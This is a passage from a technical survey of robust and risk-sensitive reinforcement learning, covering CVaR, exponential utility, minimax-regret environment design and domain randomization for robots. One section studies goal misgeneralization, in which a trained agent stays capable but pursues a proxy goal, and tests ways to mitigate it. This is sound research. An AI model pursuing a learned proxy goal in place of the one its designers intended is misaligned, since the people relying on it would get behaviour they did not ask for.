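*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proved that this kind of CVaR is also a worst case over models. The adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by a factor at each step, and the product of the factors along any run must not exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$ the limit is 20, so the adversary can double the probability of each of four unlucky transitions in a row, but not five.

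An agent can instead apply CVaR separately at each step, which gives the adversary a fresh budget every time and is equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular set. Chow and colleagues describe the rectangular version as very conservative, but it does not always give a lower value than a shared budget at the same level. With $\alpha=0.2$, a fresh budget at each step raises the walking robot's chance of falling from 0.01 to 0.05 and gives a value of 6.90. The shared budget gives a value of 6.19, because the adversary can save more of it for later each time the robot stays upright.

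Finding the best policy for the CVaR of a whole run is difficult. Chow and colleagues added the remaining risk level to the state and applied value iteration. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that this method can produce a bad policy. In one example, it estimated a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR was 0, and in general the loss has no upper limit. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a case where starting risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same remaining level, but each requires a different action there. No policy that depends only on the state and the remaining level can therefore be right for all three.

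### Charging the adversary for pessimism

Exponential utility has no cut-off between the tail and the rest. It scores a policy by

$$U_\beta=-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{-\beta z_i},$$

where a larger $\beta>0$ means more aversion to risk. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (2026) traces its use in MDPs to work by Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1972. For small $\beta$, the score is roughly the average return minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. Reversing the sign of $\beta$ makes the agent risk-seeking, which matters for some forms of domain randomization.

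This score is also the result of a game. Suppose the adversary may choose any probabilities $q$ but must pay $1/\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. It minimizes the agent's average return plus that payment. Define

$$q_i^*=\frac{p_i\,e^{-\beta z_i}}{\sum_jp_j\,e^{-\beta z_j}} .$$

Writing out the divergence between $q$ and $q^*$ and rearranging gives

$$\sum_iq_iz_i+\frac1\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)=U_\beta+\frac1\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|q^*).$$

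The adversary minimizes the left side. On the right, only the last term depends on $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $q=q^*$. The minimum is therefore $U_\beta$, so an agent that maximizes exponential utility is playing against this adversary even if the program has no second player.

| $\beta$ | Fast | Careful | Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 76.1 | 71.9 | 28.7 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 | 59.0 | 28.6 |
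| 0.5 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 25.4 |

The winner again changes from Fast to Careful to Crawl. But choosing $\beta$ does not define an uncertainty set. *InFlow* (2026), which applies this objective to energy storage, notes that $\beta$ sets the penalty for a departure, not its maximum size. At $\beta=0.05$, the adversary raises the probability of ice to 0.58 against Careful, a divergence of 1.11. Against Crawl, which loses little on ice, it raises the probability only to 0.08, a divergence of 0.01.

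The guarantee weakens gradually as the true distribution moves away from the forecast. Rearranging the game gives

$$\sum_iq_iz_i\ \ge\ U_\beta-\frac1\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)\qquad\text{for every }q.$$

If ice became certain, Careful would return 10, but its bound at $\beta=0.05$ would be about −1. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) derives a similar bound on the probability of a bad run. For Careful under the original forecast, the bound on the chance of a return of 10 or less is 30 percent, while the true chance is 5 percent. Both bounds are valid but can be too loose to help a designer.

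In a process with many steps, the designer must also decide where to apply the utility. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, apply it to the value of the next state at every step. They prove that this is the same problem as a robust MDP whose adversary pays a KL penalty at every step. It has a Bellman equation, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal:

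$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)-\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\ln\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,e^{-\beta V(s')}\Big\}.$$

Applying the utility once to the whole discounted return gives a different policy. Discounting shrinks later gains and losses before the utility is applied, so the agent becomes less cautious over time. With $\gamma=0.9$, its effective $\beta$ falls to a tenth of its original value after 22 steps.

### Where noise and an adversary give the same controller

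In linear systems with quadratic costs, the link between risk and robustness is especially close. Suppose the total cost is $C$ and Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 disturbs the state. A risk-sensitive controller minimizes

$$\frac2\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C/2}\big].$$

By the same argument as before, this equals the highest value an adversary can achieve for the expected cost minus a penalty of $2/\beta$ per unit of KL divergence. Shifting the mean of the noise by $w$ creates a divergence of $w^2/2$, so the penalty for a push of size $w$ is $w^2/\beta$, which is the penalty on squared force from H-infinity control. The adversary would also widen the noise, but that does not change which controller is best.

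Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* that the risk-sensitive problem and the zero-sum game have the same optimal controller if $1/\beta$ equals the adversary's penalty per unit of squared force. In *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2021) use this equivalence to solve the risk-sensitive problem by training against a hypothetical adversary, because the exponential makes the gradient of the risk-sensitive objective hard to work with.

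The previous section's controller corrects a share $k$ of each deviation. The best share depends on the risk parameter $\beta$. It is 0.62 at $\beta=0$, 0.68 at $\beta=1/8$ and 0.76 at $\beta=1/4$, and it approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 1/2. Raising $\beta$ from 0 toward 1/2 therefore covers the whole range between the best controller for noise and the best one for a steady push. Above 1/2, no controller keeps the objective finite.

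The guarantee is stronger for linear quadratic Gaussian control than for exponential utility in general. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, note that the optimal controller has the stability guarantee of H-infinity control, which limits the amplification of the modelling error to $\sqrt\beta$. At $\beta=1/4$ that limit is 1/2. The result depends on linear dynamics, so it does not apply to a walking robot trained with the same objective.

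### Training on the worst simulators

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, brought CVaR to deep reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a distribution over simulators, for example by drawing the robot's mass and friction from bell curves, and a tail fraction $\epsilon$. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Draw 240 simulators from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each.
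3. Keep the fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns.
4. Update the policy on those episodes with TRPO.

Starting with a small $\epsilon$ made learning unstable, because an agent that trains only on its failures is unlikely to find a good way to move. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all episodes for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

The algorithm differs slightly from the objective in the paper. The objective averages over the simulators with the lowest expected returns. The algorithm selects individual episodes instead, and a single episode is not enough to tell a difficult simulator from bad luck in an easy one, so the selected episodes include both.

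The policies were tested on a one-legged hopper over a grid of torso masses, friction coefficients and joint properties. The first row of the table is for a policy trained on a single simulator with average physics.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| $\epsilon=1$ | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| $\epsilon=0.5$ | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
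| $\epsilon=0.2$ | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| $\epsilon=0.1$ | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| $\epsilon=0.05$ | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

Much of the improvement came from training on varied simulators, which nearly doubled the mean and more than tripled the 10th percentile even with $\epsilon=1$. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 reduced the mean by 5 percent and more than doubled the 10th percentile, a good trade for a designer worried about falls. But lowering $\epsilon$ did not always help. The tail was worse at 0.5 than at 1, and the 10th percentile was lower at 0.05 than at 0.1, possibly because learning is noisier with only 12 episodes left for each update.

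An exact solution at $\epsilon=0.1$ would guarantee a minimum average return under any true distribution that makes no simulator more than ten times as likely as the designer assumed. EPOpt's training doesn't certify that minimum. In a separate test, the hopper also coped with a broad range of torso masses when training had varied only the other properties, although it did better when training had varied the mass too.

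### Averaging over a distribution of models

With $\epsilon=1$, EPOpt maximizes the average return over the whole distribution of simulators. Researchers often call this a soft-robust objective, though Zhang, Hu and Li use the term for the KL penalty. The designer only needs to choose the distribution, or prior. But the guarantee covers only the average under that prior, and a policy with a high average can still have a very low return in a rare model, as Fast does on the three floors.

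The designer can correct a poor prior with data from the real system. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this in simulation, with a "real" hopper far from the centre of the prior. After each episode, they gave more weight to the simulators that best explained the observed movements. The policy could hop without falling after five episodes on the target, and it was good after 11. They estimate that TRPO without a simulator would have needed more than 20,000 episodes.

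### Robustness from random actions

SAC and other methods with an entropy bonus belong to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the entropy bonus protects against certain changes in the reward and the dynamics.

Their simplest example is a single choice between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With an entropy weight of 1, the maximum-entropy policy takes the first action with probability $e^2/(e^2+e)$, or about 0.73. Suppose an adversary that knows the policy can replace each reward $r$ with $\tilde r$, as long as the average of $e^{r-\tilde r}$ over the two actions is at most 1. It can lower one reward only by raising the other, and always by less than 0.7. Always taking the first action then guarantees an expected reward of about 1.31, flipping a coin guarantees 1.50, and the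 maximum-entropy policy guarantees 1.62, which is the most any policy can guarantee.

For changes in the dynamics, the theorem has a condition that is easy to overlook. To be robust for a reward $r$, the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r=\frac1T\ln r+\mathcal{H}(s'|s,a),$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the next state. Eysenbach and Levine state plainly that the method is not robust for the reward it trains on. The reward $r$ must be positive and the entropy finite, so a deterministic simulator with continuous states fails the condition. The designer chooses the entropy weight, and a larger one gives a larger uncertainty set. That set also depends on the policy and differs from the usual KL and H-infinity sets, so it may not contain the faults the designer has in mind.

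In one experiment, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search looked for the most damaging position of the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy agents both succeeded when the hole moved only slightly. Only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded beyond that. With a large entropy weight, maximum-entropy training also matched or beat Tessler and colleagues' action adversaries when the robots' masses changed. Entropy alone still seems to leave room for improvement, since all four adversarial methods in a later comparison by Reddi and colleagues (2023) were more robust to altered physics than plain SAC.

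### Recent tests of moderate adversaries

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support restraining the adversary. Kim and Sreenath's RAPO and Li and colleagues' BAR-PPO, which both do this, did well in the tests described earlier, but they also change things other than the degree of caution.

While developing RACER, Wu and colleagues trained a simulated walker with three kinds of adversary that differed in how they responded to the risk of a fall, using five seeds for each. One eased off when the robot was close to falling, another attacked harder, and the third ignored the risk. Easing off gave much higher returns and less variation between seeds, while attacking harder destabilized training. This is good evidence that a moderate adversary can make learning easier. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because the returns were measured during training, and part of the gain may come from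 facing a gentler opponent.

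## Does minimizing regret avoid excessive caution?

A restrained adversary still gains by steering toward environments with low returns, even when no policy could do better there. Suppose the delivery robot from the three-floor example may also find its door locked, in which case every policy earns 0. Fast, Careful and Crawl now all have a worst-case return of 0, so the maximin rule ranks them equally. Their regret is also 0 when the door is locked, because no policy could earn more. Their largest regrets therefore stay at 40, 20 and 70, and Savage's rule still picks Careful.

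A nearly hopeless environment can make the maximin rule choose an overly cautious policy, which is worse than leaving it with a tie. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares two policies in two environments. One policy earns 0 in both, while the other earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The maximin rule picks the policy that earns 0, giving up 100 in the first environment to avoid losing 1 in the second. That policy's largest regret is 100 and the other's is 1, so minimizing the largest regret picks the other policy.

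Regret also changes which conditions an adversary chooses. If the robot can choose its policy at random, it minimizes its worst-case expected regret by picking Fast one-third of the time and Careful otherwise, which gives an expected regret of 13.3 on each of the three floors. An adversary can keep the robot from getting below 13.3 by making the floor dry two-thirds of the time and wet otherwise, whereas the return-minimizing adversary always chose ice.

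### Building environments with high regret

Dennis and colleagues developed this idea into a training method. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses their values to suit the agent's current policy. They call this unsupervised environment design. One complete setting of the parameters, $\theta$, is a level. If $R(\pi,\theta)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in that level, the objective is

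$$\min_\pi\ \max_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',\theta)-R(\pi,\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum over $\pi'$ is the hard part, since nobody knows the best achievable return in a level that an algorithm has just built. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
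2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

An impossible level gives the adversary no reward, because both agents fail. In the maze task, the reward also favors starting with easy levels. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ of at most $T$ receives $1-0.9M/T$. With $T=250$, if the protagonist fails, the estimated regret is 0.91 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps, but only 0.64 for one that takes it 100 steps. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, and has to build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

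### What holds at equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the three players are in a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist cannot gain by changing their strategies together. The adversary and antagonist then act as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, so the minimax theorem applies.

Without the second condition, the three players can reach an equilibrium in which the protagonist has learned nothing. Suppose the adversary builds only impossible mazes and both agents stand still. Neither agent can gain by moving, and the adversary cannot gain by building a solvable maze, since both agents would fail there too. Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs badly.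 They also acknowledge that training may not converge.

When outcomes divide clearly into success and failure, a minimax-regret policy succeeds in every solvable level, meaning every level where success is possible, if two conditions hold. First, returns differ less within each class than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. Second, some policy succeeds in every solvable level. That policy's regret is always below the gap. Any policy that fails in a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimize the largest regret.

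Maximizing the average return does not guarantee success in every level, even when some policy achieves it. In another of their examples, one policy earns 75 in each of five levels, which counts as success. Five other policies each fail in a different level, earning 0 there and 100 in the other four. Whatever distribution over levels the designer chooses, at least one of these five averages 80 or more, which is higher than the reliable policy's 75. The largest regret of each unreliable policy is 100, compared with 25 for the reliable one.

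### Transfer to unfamiliar mazes

To test PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues let the adversary place an agent, a goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a grid with 169 free squares. The agents saw only a 5-by-5 patch around themselves. The baselines included domain randomization, with uniformly random positions, and a plain minimax adversary, which built grids the same way as PAIRED's adversary but tried to lower the protagonist's return. The researchers trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts at every test environment.

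All the methods performed well when only the number of scattered blocks changed, although the minimax agents did clearly worse with 50 blocks. The methods differed more in hand-designed environments. In a labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 percent of attempts, minimax agents in 10 percent and domain-randomization agents in none. In a more difficult maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of attempts and the others never did.

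These results show that an adaptive adversary can find useful structure that random placement rarely produces. They are weaker evidence against domain randomization in general, because a designer could generate random corridors instead of random blocks. PAIRED also failed 82 percent of its attempts at the hardest maze.

On MuJoCo's hopper, the adversary applied torques with a limit that rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength. At the highest limit, the minimax adversary drove the return to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary left the task solvable, and its protagonist performed better when mass and friction were changed. A designer could have capped the minimax adversary's force, as Pinto and colleagues did in RARL, so the experiment mainly shows that minimizing regret reduces the need for such tuning.

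The adversary still has to discover solvable levels. When Dennis and colleagues made it fill the grid square by square, its early random levels were mostly impossible to solve, so it got no useful signal from either agent. With this method, the longest paths the protagonist learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when the adversary placed one object at a time.

### Replaying and editing levels

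Later methods made the search easier by selecting levels instead of learning to build them. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR), in which a generator draws levels at random and the agent plays them without learning. The algorithm stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, and the agent trains only on those. REPAIRED replaces the random generator with PAIRED's adversary and gives each of PAIRED's two agents its own store. In theory, both methods also lead to minimax-regret policies at equilibrium.

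Robust PLR can repeat a useful level only after the generator happens to produce it. ACCEL, a 2022 method by Jack Parker-Holder and coauthors, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as removing a wall, and keeps the new versions with high estimated regret. ACCEL can therefore turn one rare, useful level into many similar ones.

Without an antagonist, these methods need another estimate of the best achievable return. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two common substitutes. One uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. If the agent has always failed in a maze where 0.9 is achievable, this estimate puts its regret at 0 instead of 0.9, the same as in an impossible maze. Luck can also make the estimate too high. If every policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true regret is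 0, but after one lucky episode the estimate is about 0.5. The other substitute averages the critic's errors at the steps where the outcome was better than predicted. This helps find levels where the agent can still learn, but it does not measure regret directly.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

Even an exact measure of regret can mislead training. Beukman and colleagues consider two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is turn left or right at random with equal probability, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 in each maze. The level space also has many ordinary mazes where success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0, so regret there is at most 0.9.

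An adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing the two T-mazes, although the agent has nothing left to learn there, so the ordinary mazes disappear from training. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. An agent that solves every ordinary maze and one that solves none both have a largest regret of 1, as long as both flip a coin in the T-mazes. Both follow minimax-regret policies, so the objective does not favor the better agent.

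Their remedy is to solve a series of games, starting with the usual minimax-regret game. The algorithm then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation it can encounter in the levels the first adversary used. A second adversary chooses among the remaining levels, and the agent may change its behaviour only in situations it could not have encountered in the earlier levels. The process repeats until the adversaries have covered every level. Each new game leaves regret unchanged in the earlier levels and cannot raise the largest regret among the rest. Beukman and colleagues call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax-regret policy.

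Minimizing regret afresh in every situation would be simpler, but it can break the original guarantee. In one example, an agent must bet 100 dollars on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. Trusting the signal wins 98 dollars on average, for a regret of 2. If the agent instead recalculates regret after seeing the signal, it treats both levels as possible and ignores their probabilities, so it flips a coin. Its regret over the whole task then rises to 100.

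Beukman and colleagues implemented the refinement in an algorithm called ReMiDi, built on robust PLR. In one test, the agent had to find the correct lever among 64. In some levels it could see the answer, and it earned 1 for a correct pull and −1 for a wrong one. In others the answer was hidden, and the reward and penalty were ten times as large. Random guessing gives a regret of about 19.7 in the hidden levels, while regret in the visible ones never exceeds 2. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on the hidden levels, and its agents did not learn to use the answer when they could see it. ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible, and guessed as well as robust PLR's when it was hidden.

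Another test used simulated robots. In some levels, the robot had to walk while a disturbance rescaled its motor commands. In others, it had to guess an arbitrary hidden action for a large reward or penalty. The minimax-return adversary selected the levels where the agent's return was lowest. The table shows the average return on undisturbed walking over ten training runs.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
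|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Minimax return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The guessing levels dominated training for both baselines, so their robots got little practice walking. Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have a lot of irreducible regret, and they calculated regret exactly. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because inexact estimates of regret do not always favour the levels with irreducible regret. ReMiDi must also determine whether an observed situation could have occurred in an earlier level, which is easy in their deterministic simulators but may be impractical elsewhere.

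### Learning the wrong goal

Minimizing regret may also help with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese elsewhere. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing such a proxy goal there can reduce the agent's true reward.

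Their first theorem explains why average return permits this. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let a share $\alpha$ of training levels be distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average during training. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return may stop at this policy. If a share $\beta$ of levels is distinguishing after deployment, and pursuing the proxy goal can lose more than $C$ in each, the policy's average return may fall short of the best by more than $\beta C$. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but does not predict how often it will occur.

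The second theorem concerns regret. If the agent can observe the whole level, a single policy can be optimal in all levels, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its expected regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution of those levels. The guarantee is strong because the condition is hard to meet. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agent trained for average return may fail completely in 1 percent of levels, whereas minimax regret requires it to come within 0.01 of the best return in each one.

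The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot observe the whole level. Let $G(\pi,\Lambda)$ be a policy's average regret over a distribution of levels $\Lambda$. The bound on the shortfall after deployment becomes

$$\varepsilon+\Big[\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G(\pi,\Lambda)-\min_\pi G(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\Big].$$

In the T-maze example, the first term in brackets is 1. The second term is 0 if the agent later meets only ordinary mazes that it could have learned to solve. The bound then allows a shortfall of 1, but only 0.9 is available in any ordinary maze, so the bound guarantees nothing about the agent's performance there.

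Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first world and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests, and because keys were usually scarce, it could learn to value them for their own sake. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. Each method based on regret used two estimates of the best return: the highest return seen so far in a level, and the true optimum computed by a separate program.

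Domain randomization misgeneralized in the corner and key tasks unless at least about 10 percent of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1 percent was enough. In the corner task, every version of robust PLR and ACCEL avoided misgeneralizing at 1 percent. ACCEL with exact optima was robust in all three tasks at every positive share, even one level in 100,000, although the edits in these experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

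In the dish task, longer training gradually overcame the problem for domain randomization at a share of 0.1 percent, but at lower shares it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same amount of training, because the agents also had to play levels for evaluation. The size of the advantage is partly due to the task's design. The mouse's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one, which made the wrong goal easier to learn. With one layer for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust.

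ACCEL failed most clearly in the key task, when it used the highest return seen so far to estimate the best achievable return. Distinguishing levels contained few chests, so the agent rarely earned much by chance and the estimate was too low. ACCEL then selected the wrong levels, and its agents did worse than those trained with domain randomization. Even some successful mice had positions where they would not fetch the cheese.

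Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested the same search methods with an adversary that minimized return. In the corner task, unsolvable mazes filled about 80 percent of its store for most training mixtures, although only about 18 percent of random mazes with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable. The agents failed even in ordinary levels. Using regret avoided this instance of the locked-door problem.

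### What regret leaves to the designer

Minimizing regret removes the caution that comes from hopeless environments, but not the caution that comes from unlikely, solvable ones. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting an oily floor, where Crawl earns 90 and the other policies earn 0. The largest regret is now 90 for both Fast and Careful, and 70 for Crawl, so minimizing the largest regret leads to Crawl. A designer who trusts the forecast has no more reason to accept this choice than before.

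The designer must still decide which levels exist. In the 2025 experiments, when training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL avoided misgeneralization only if its edits could create them. The reward must also be correct in those levels. If it mistakenly rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, even an exact regret calculation will reinforce the wrong goal. The scale of the reward matters too, as in the lever game, where higher stakes drew the adversary toward the hidden answers.

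Adding a policy that the minimax regret rule rejects can also change its choice among the others, which cannot happen with the maximin rule. With the original three floors, suppose an engineer offers the robot skates, which earn 100 on ice and 0 elsewhere. Skates have a largest regret of 100, so the rule rejects them. But they raise the best achievable return on ice, and the largest regrets of Fast, Careful and Crawl become 100, 90 and 80. The rule therefore picks Crawl instead of Careful.

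Low regret also does not guarantee an acceptable return. Careful still earns only 10 on ice, so a designer who needs more than that must set a minimum return.

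## Should a simulator be randomized or controlled by an adversary?

Worst-case return and regret both call for an adversary that chooses the environment. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, describe a simpler method, domain randomization, as the standard way to make robot policies robust when they train in simulation. The designer chooses a distribution $p$ over the simulator's physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and maximizes the average return:

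$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[R(\pi,P_\xi)\big].$$

The training program draws a new $\xi$ at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. Any ordinary algorithm can then update the policy. An adversary that picked $\xi$ from the same range would replace the average return with the minimum return over that range.

The choice matters most when failures depend on rare combinations of parameters. Suppose five parameters vary independently, and the robot fails only when all five lie in the worst tenth of their ranges. This happens in one episode in 100,000, so a policy that always fails there loses at most 0.001 percent of the maximum return on average. Randomized training therefore does almost nothing to correct these failures, whereas an adversary would choose those conditions every time. A designer who trusts $p$ may be right to ignore such rare failures. But if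 the designer picked a uniform distribution only for convenience, one in 100,000 is not a reliable estimate of how often the real robot will fail.

### Memory and adaptation

A policy that sees only the current state must compromise, because it behaves the same way in every simulator where that state occurs, while a policy with memory can work out which simulator it is in. In the three-floor example, a robot that recognized the floor at once could use Fast when it is dry, Careful when it is wet and Crawl when it is icy. Its average return would be 90, compared with 83 for the best fixed choice, and its worst case would be 20, the same as Crawl's. Adaptation can remove much of the conflict between the average and the worst case, but in practice the robot needs time to recognize the floor and may fall on the ice before it does.

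Domain randomization encourages this behaviour without any extra training signal. Given the states and actions so far, the probability of each parameter setting is

$$p(\xi\mid\text{history})\ \propto\ p(\xi)\prod_k P_\xi(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k).$$

Suppose a floor is equally likely to be rough or slippery, and a foot slips on 5 percent of steps on the rough floor and 30 percent on the slippery one. After two slips in three steps, the probability that the floor is slippery rises from 0.5 to 0.96. The policy with the highest average return makes the best possible use of the same information, although a recurrent network doesn't explicitly apply Bayes' rule.

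Fujinami and colleagues give an example in which memory is essential. The state follows $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1, so without control its magnitude grows by 10 percent per step. A memoryless linear controller $u_t=kx_t$ works only if $|a+k|<1$, and no $k$ satisfies this for both values of $a$. The controller $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$ stabilizes both systems. Two uncontrolled steps multiply the state by $a^2=1.21$ for either value of $a$, so the next state tends to have the same sign as the previous one, and subtracting a multiple of the previous state helps in both cases. With this controller, the state eventually shrinks by about 15 percent per step.

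That controller uses memory without identifying $a$. In another of their examples, $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t+w_t$, where $w_t$ is noise and $b$ is either 1.1 or −1.1, so the direction in which a push $u_t$ will move the state is unknown. No linear controller, with or without memory, can stabilize both systems. An adaptive policy could push once, check which way the state moved and reverse direction if necessary, repeating the test if noise hid the result. This rule is not linear, but a recurrent network can represent it.

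Memory also makes training harder. Fujinami and colleagues trained one linear controller on ten simulated pendulums with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5, and lengthened its memory whenever progress stalled. The cost fell substantially only once the controller used the five most recent states. They prove that policy gradients find the best controller of a given memory length if the systems are similar enough and the starting controller stabilizes all of them at no more than eight times the minimum cost. However, the systems must be more alike as the memory grows, even though longer memory should help with more varied systems, so the theorem doesn't explain why memory helped in their examples.

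If policies can adapt to the simulator, maximizing the average return also limits the regret in each simulator. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely simulators and some adaptive policy comes within $\delta$ of the best return in every one. The policy with the best average return then has an average regret of at most $\delta$. Since regret is never negative, its regret in any one simulator is at most $M\delta$.

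Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten a bound by Xiaoyu Chen and coauthors on the return that a randomized policy can lose in the real system. If the real system is one of $M$ simulators that differ enough for the agent to tell them apart, the loss is at most of order $M^3\ln(MH)$ over an episode of $H$ steps, with rewards of at most 1 per step. For ten simulators and 1,000 steps, this expression is about 9,200, well above the maximum return of 1,000. For ten simulators and a million steps, it is about 16,000, less than 2 percent of the maximum. The agent has to identify the simulator only once, so the reward it loses while doing so matters less in a long episode.

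An adversary that can change its forces at every step removes this benefit, because past behaviour no longer reveals what comes next. If the real unknown is a load of constant weight, a robot trained against such an adversary loses the benefit unnecessarily.

### Evidence from real robots

Josh Tobin and coauthors named domain randomization in 2017, when they trained object detectors for the real world on varied simulated images. In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and coauthors varied the physics instead, in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. According to Vinitsky and colleagues, Peng's team varied friction, mass, table height and the gain of the robot's controller, among other things, and trained a robot to push a puck to a target on a real table. Rika Antonova and coauthors had already trained a policy in simulation to pivot an object, adding noise to friction and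 to the robot's actions, and transferred it to a Baxter robot.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) combined randomization with memory by using a recurrent network as the policy. Fujinami and colleagues describe the result as adaptive rather than just robust. The paper also introduced automatic domain randomization, a curriculum that sets the randomization during training so that the designer doesn't have to fix every range in advance.

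Jie Tan and coauthors (2018) used randomized physics to transfer walking policies to a four-legged robot. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and describes the method as a standard approach to transfer without further training on the robot.

These successes are better evidence of transfer than a test in a second simulator, but they don't show whether an adversary would have produced a better walking policy. Pinto and colleagues, Vinitsky and colleagues, and Kim and Sreenath all tested their adversaries on simulated robots. A fair comparison on hardware would give both methods the same simulator, training time and memory. It would also include both constant changes, such as a heavier load, and temporary ones, such as shoves, because testing only heavier loads would favour randomization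 and testing only shoves would favour training against an adversary that shoves.

### A direct comparison in simulation

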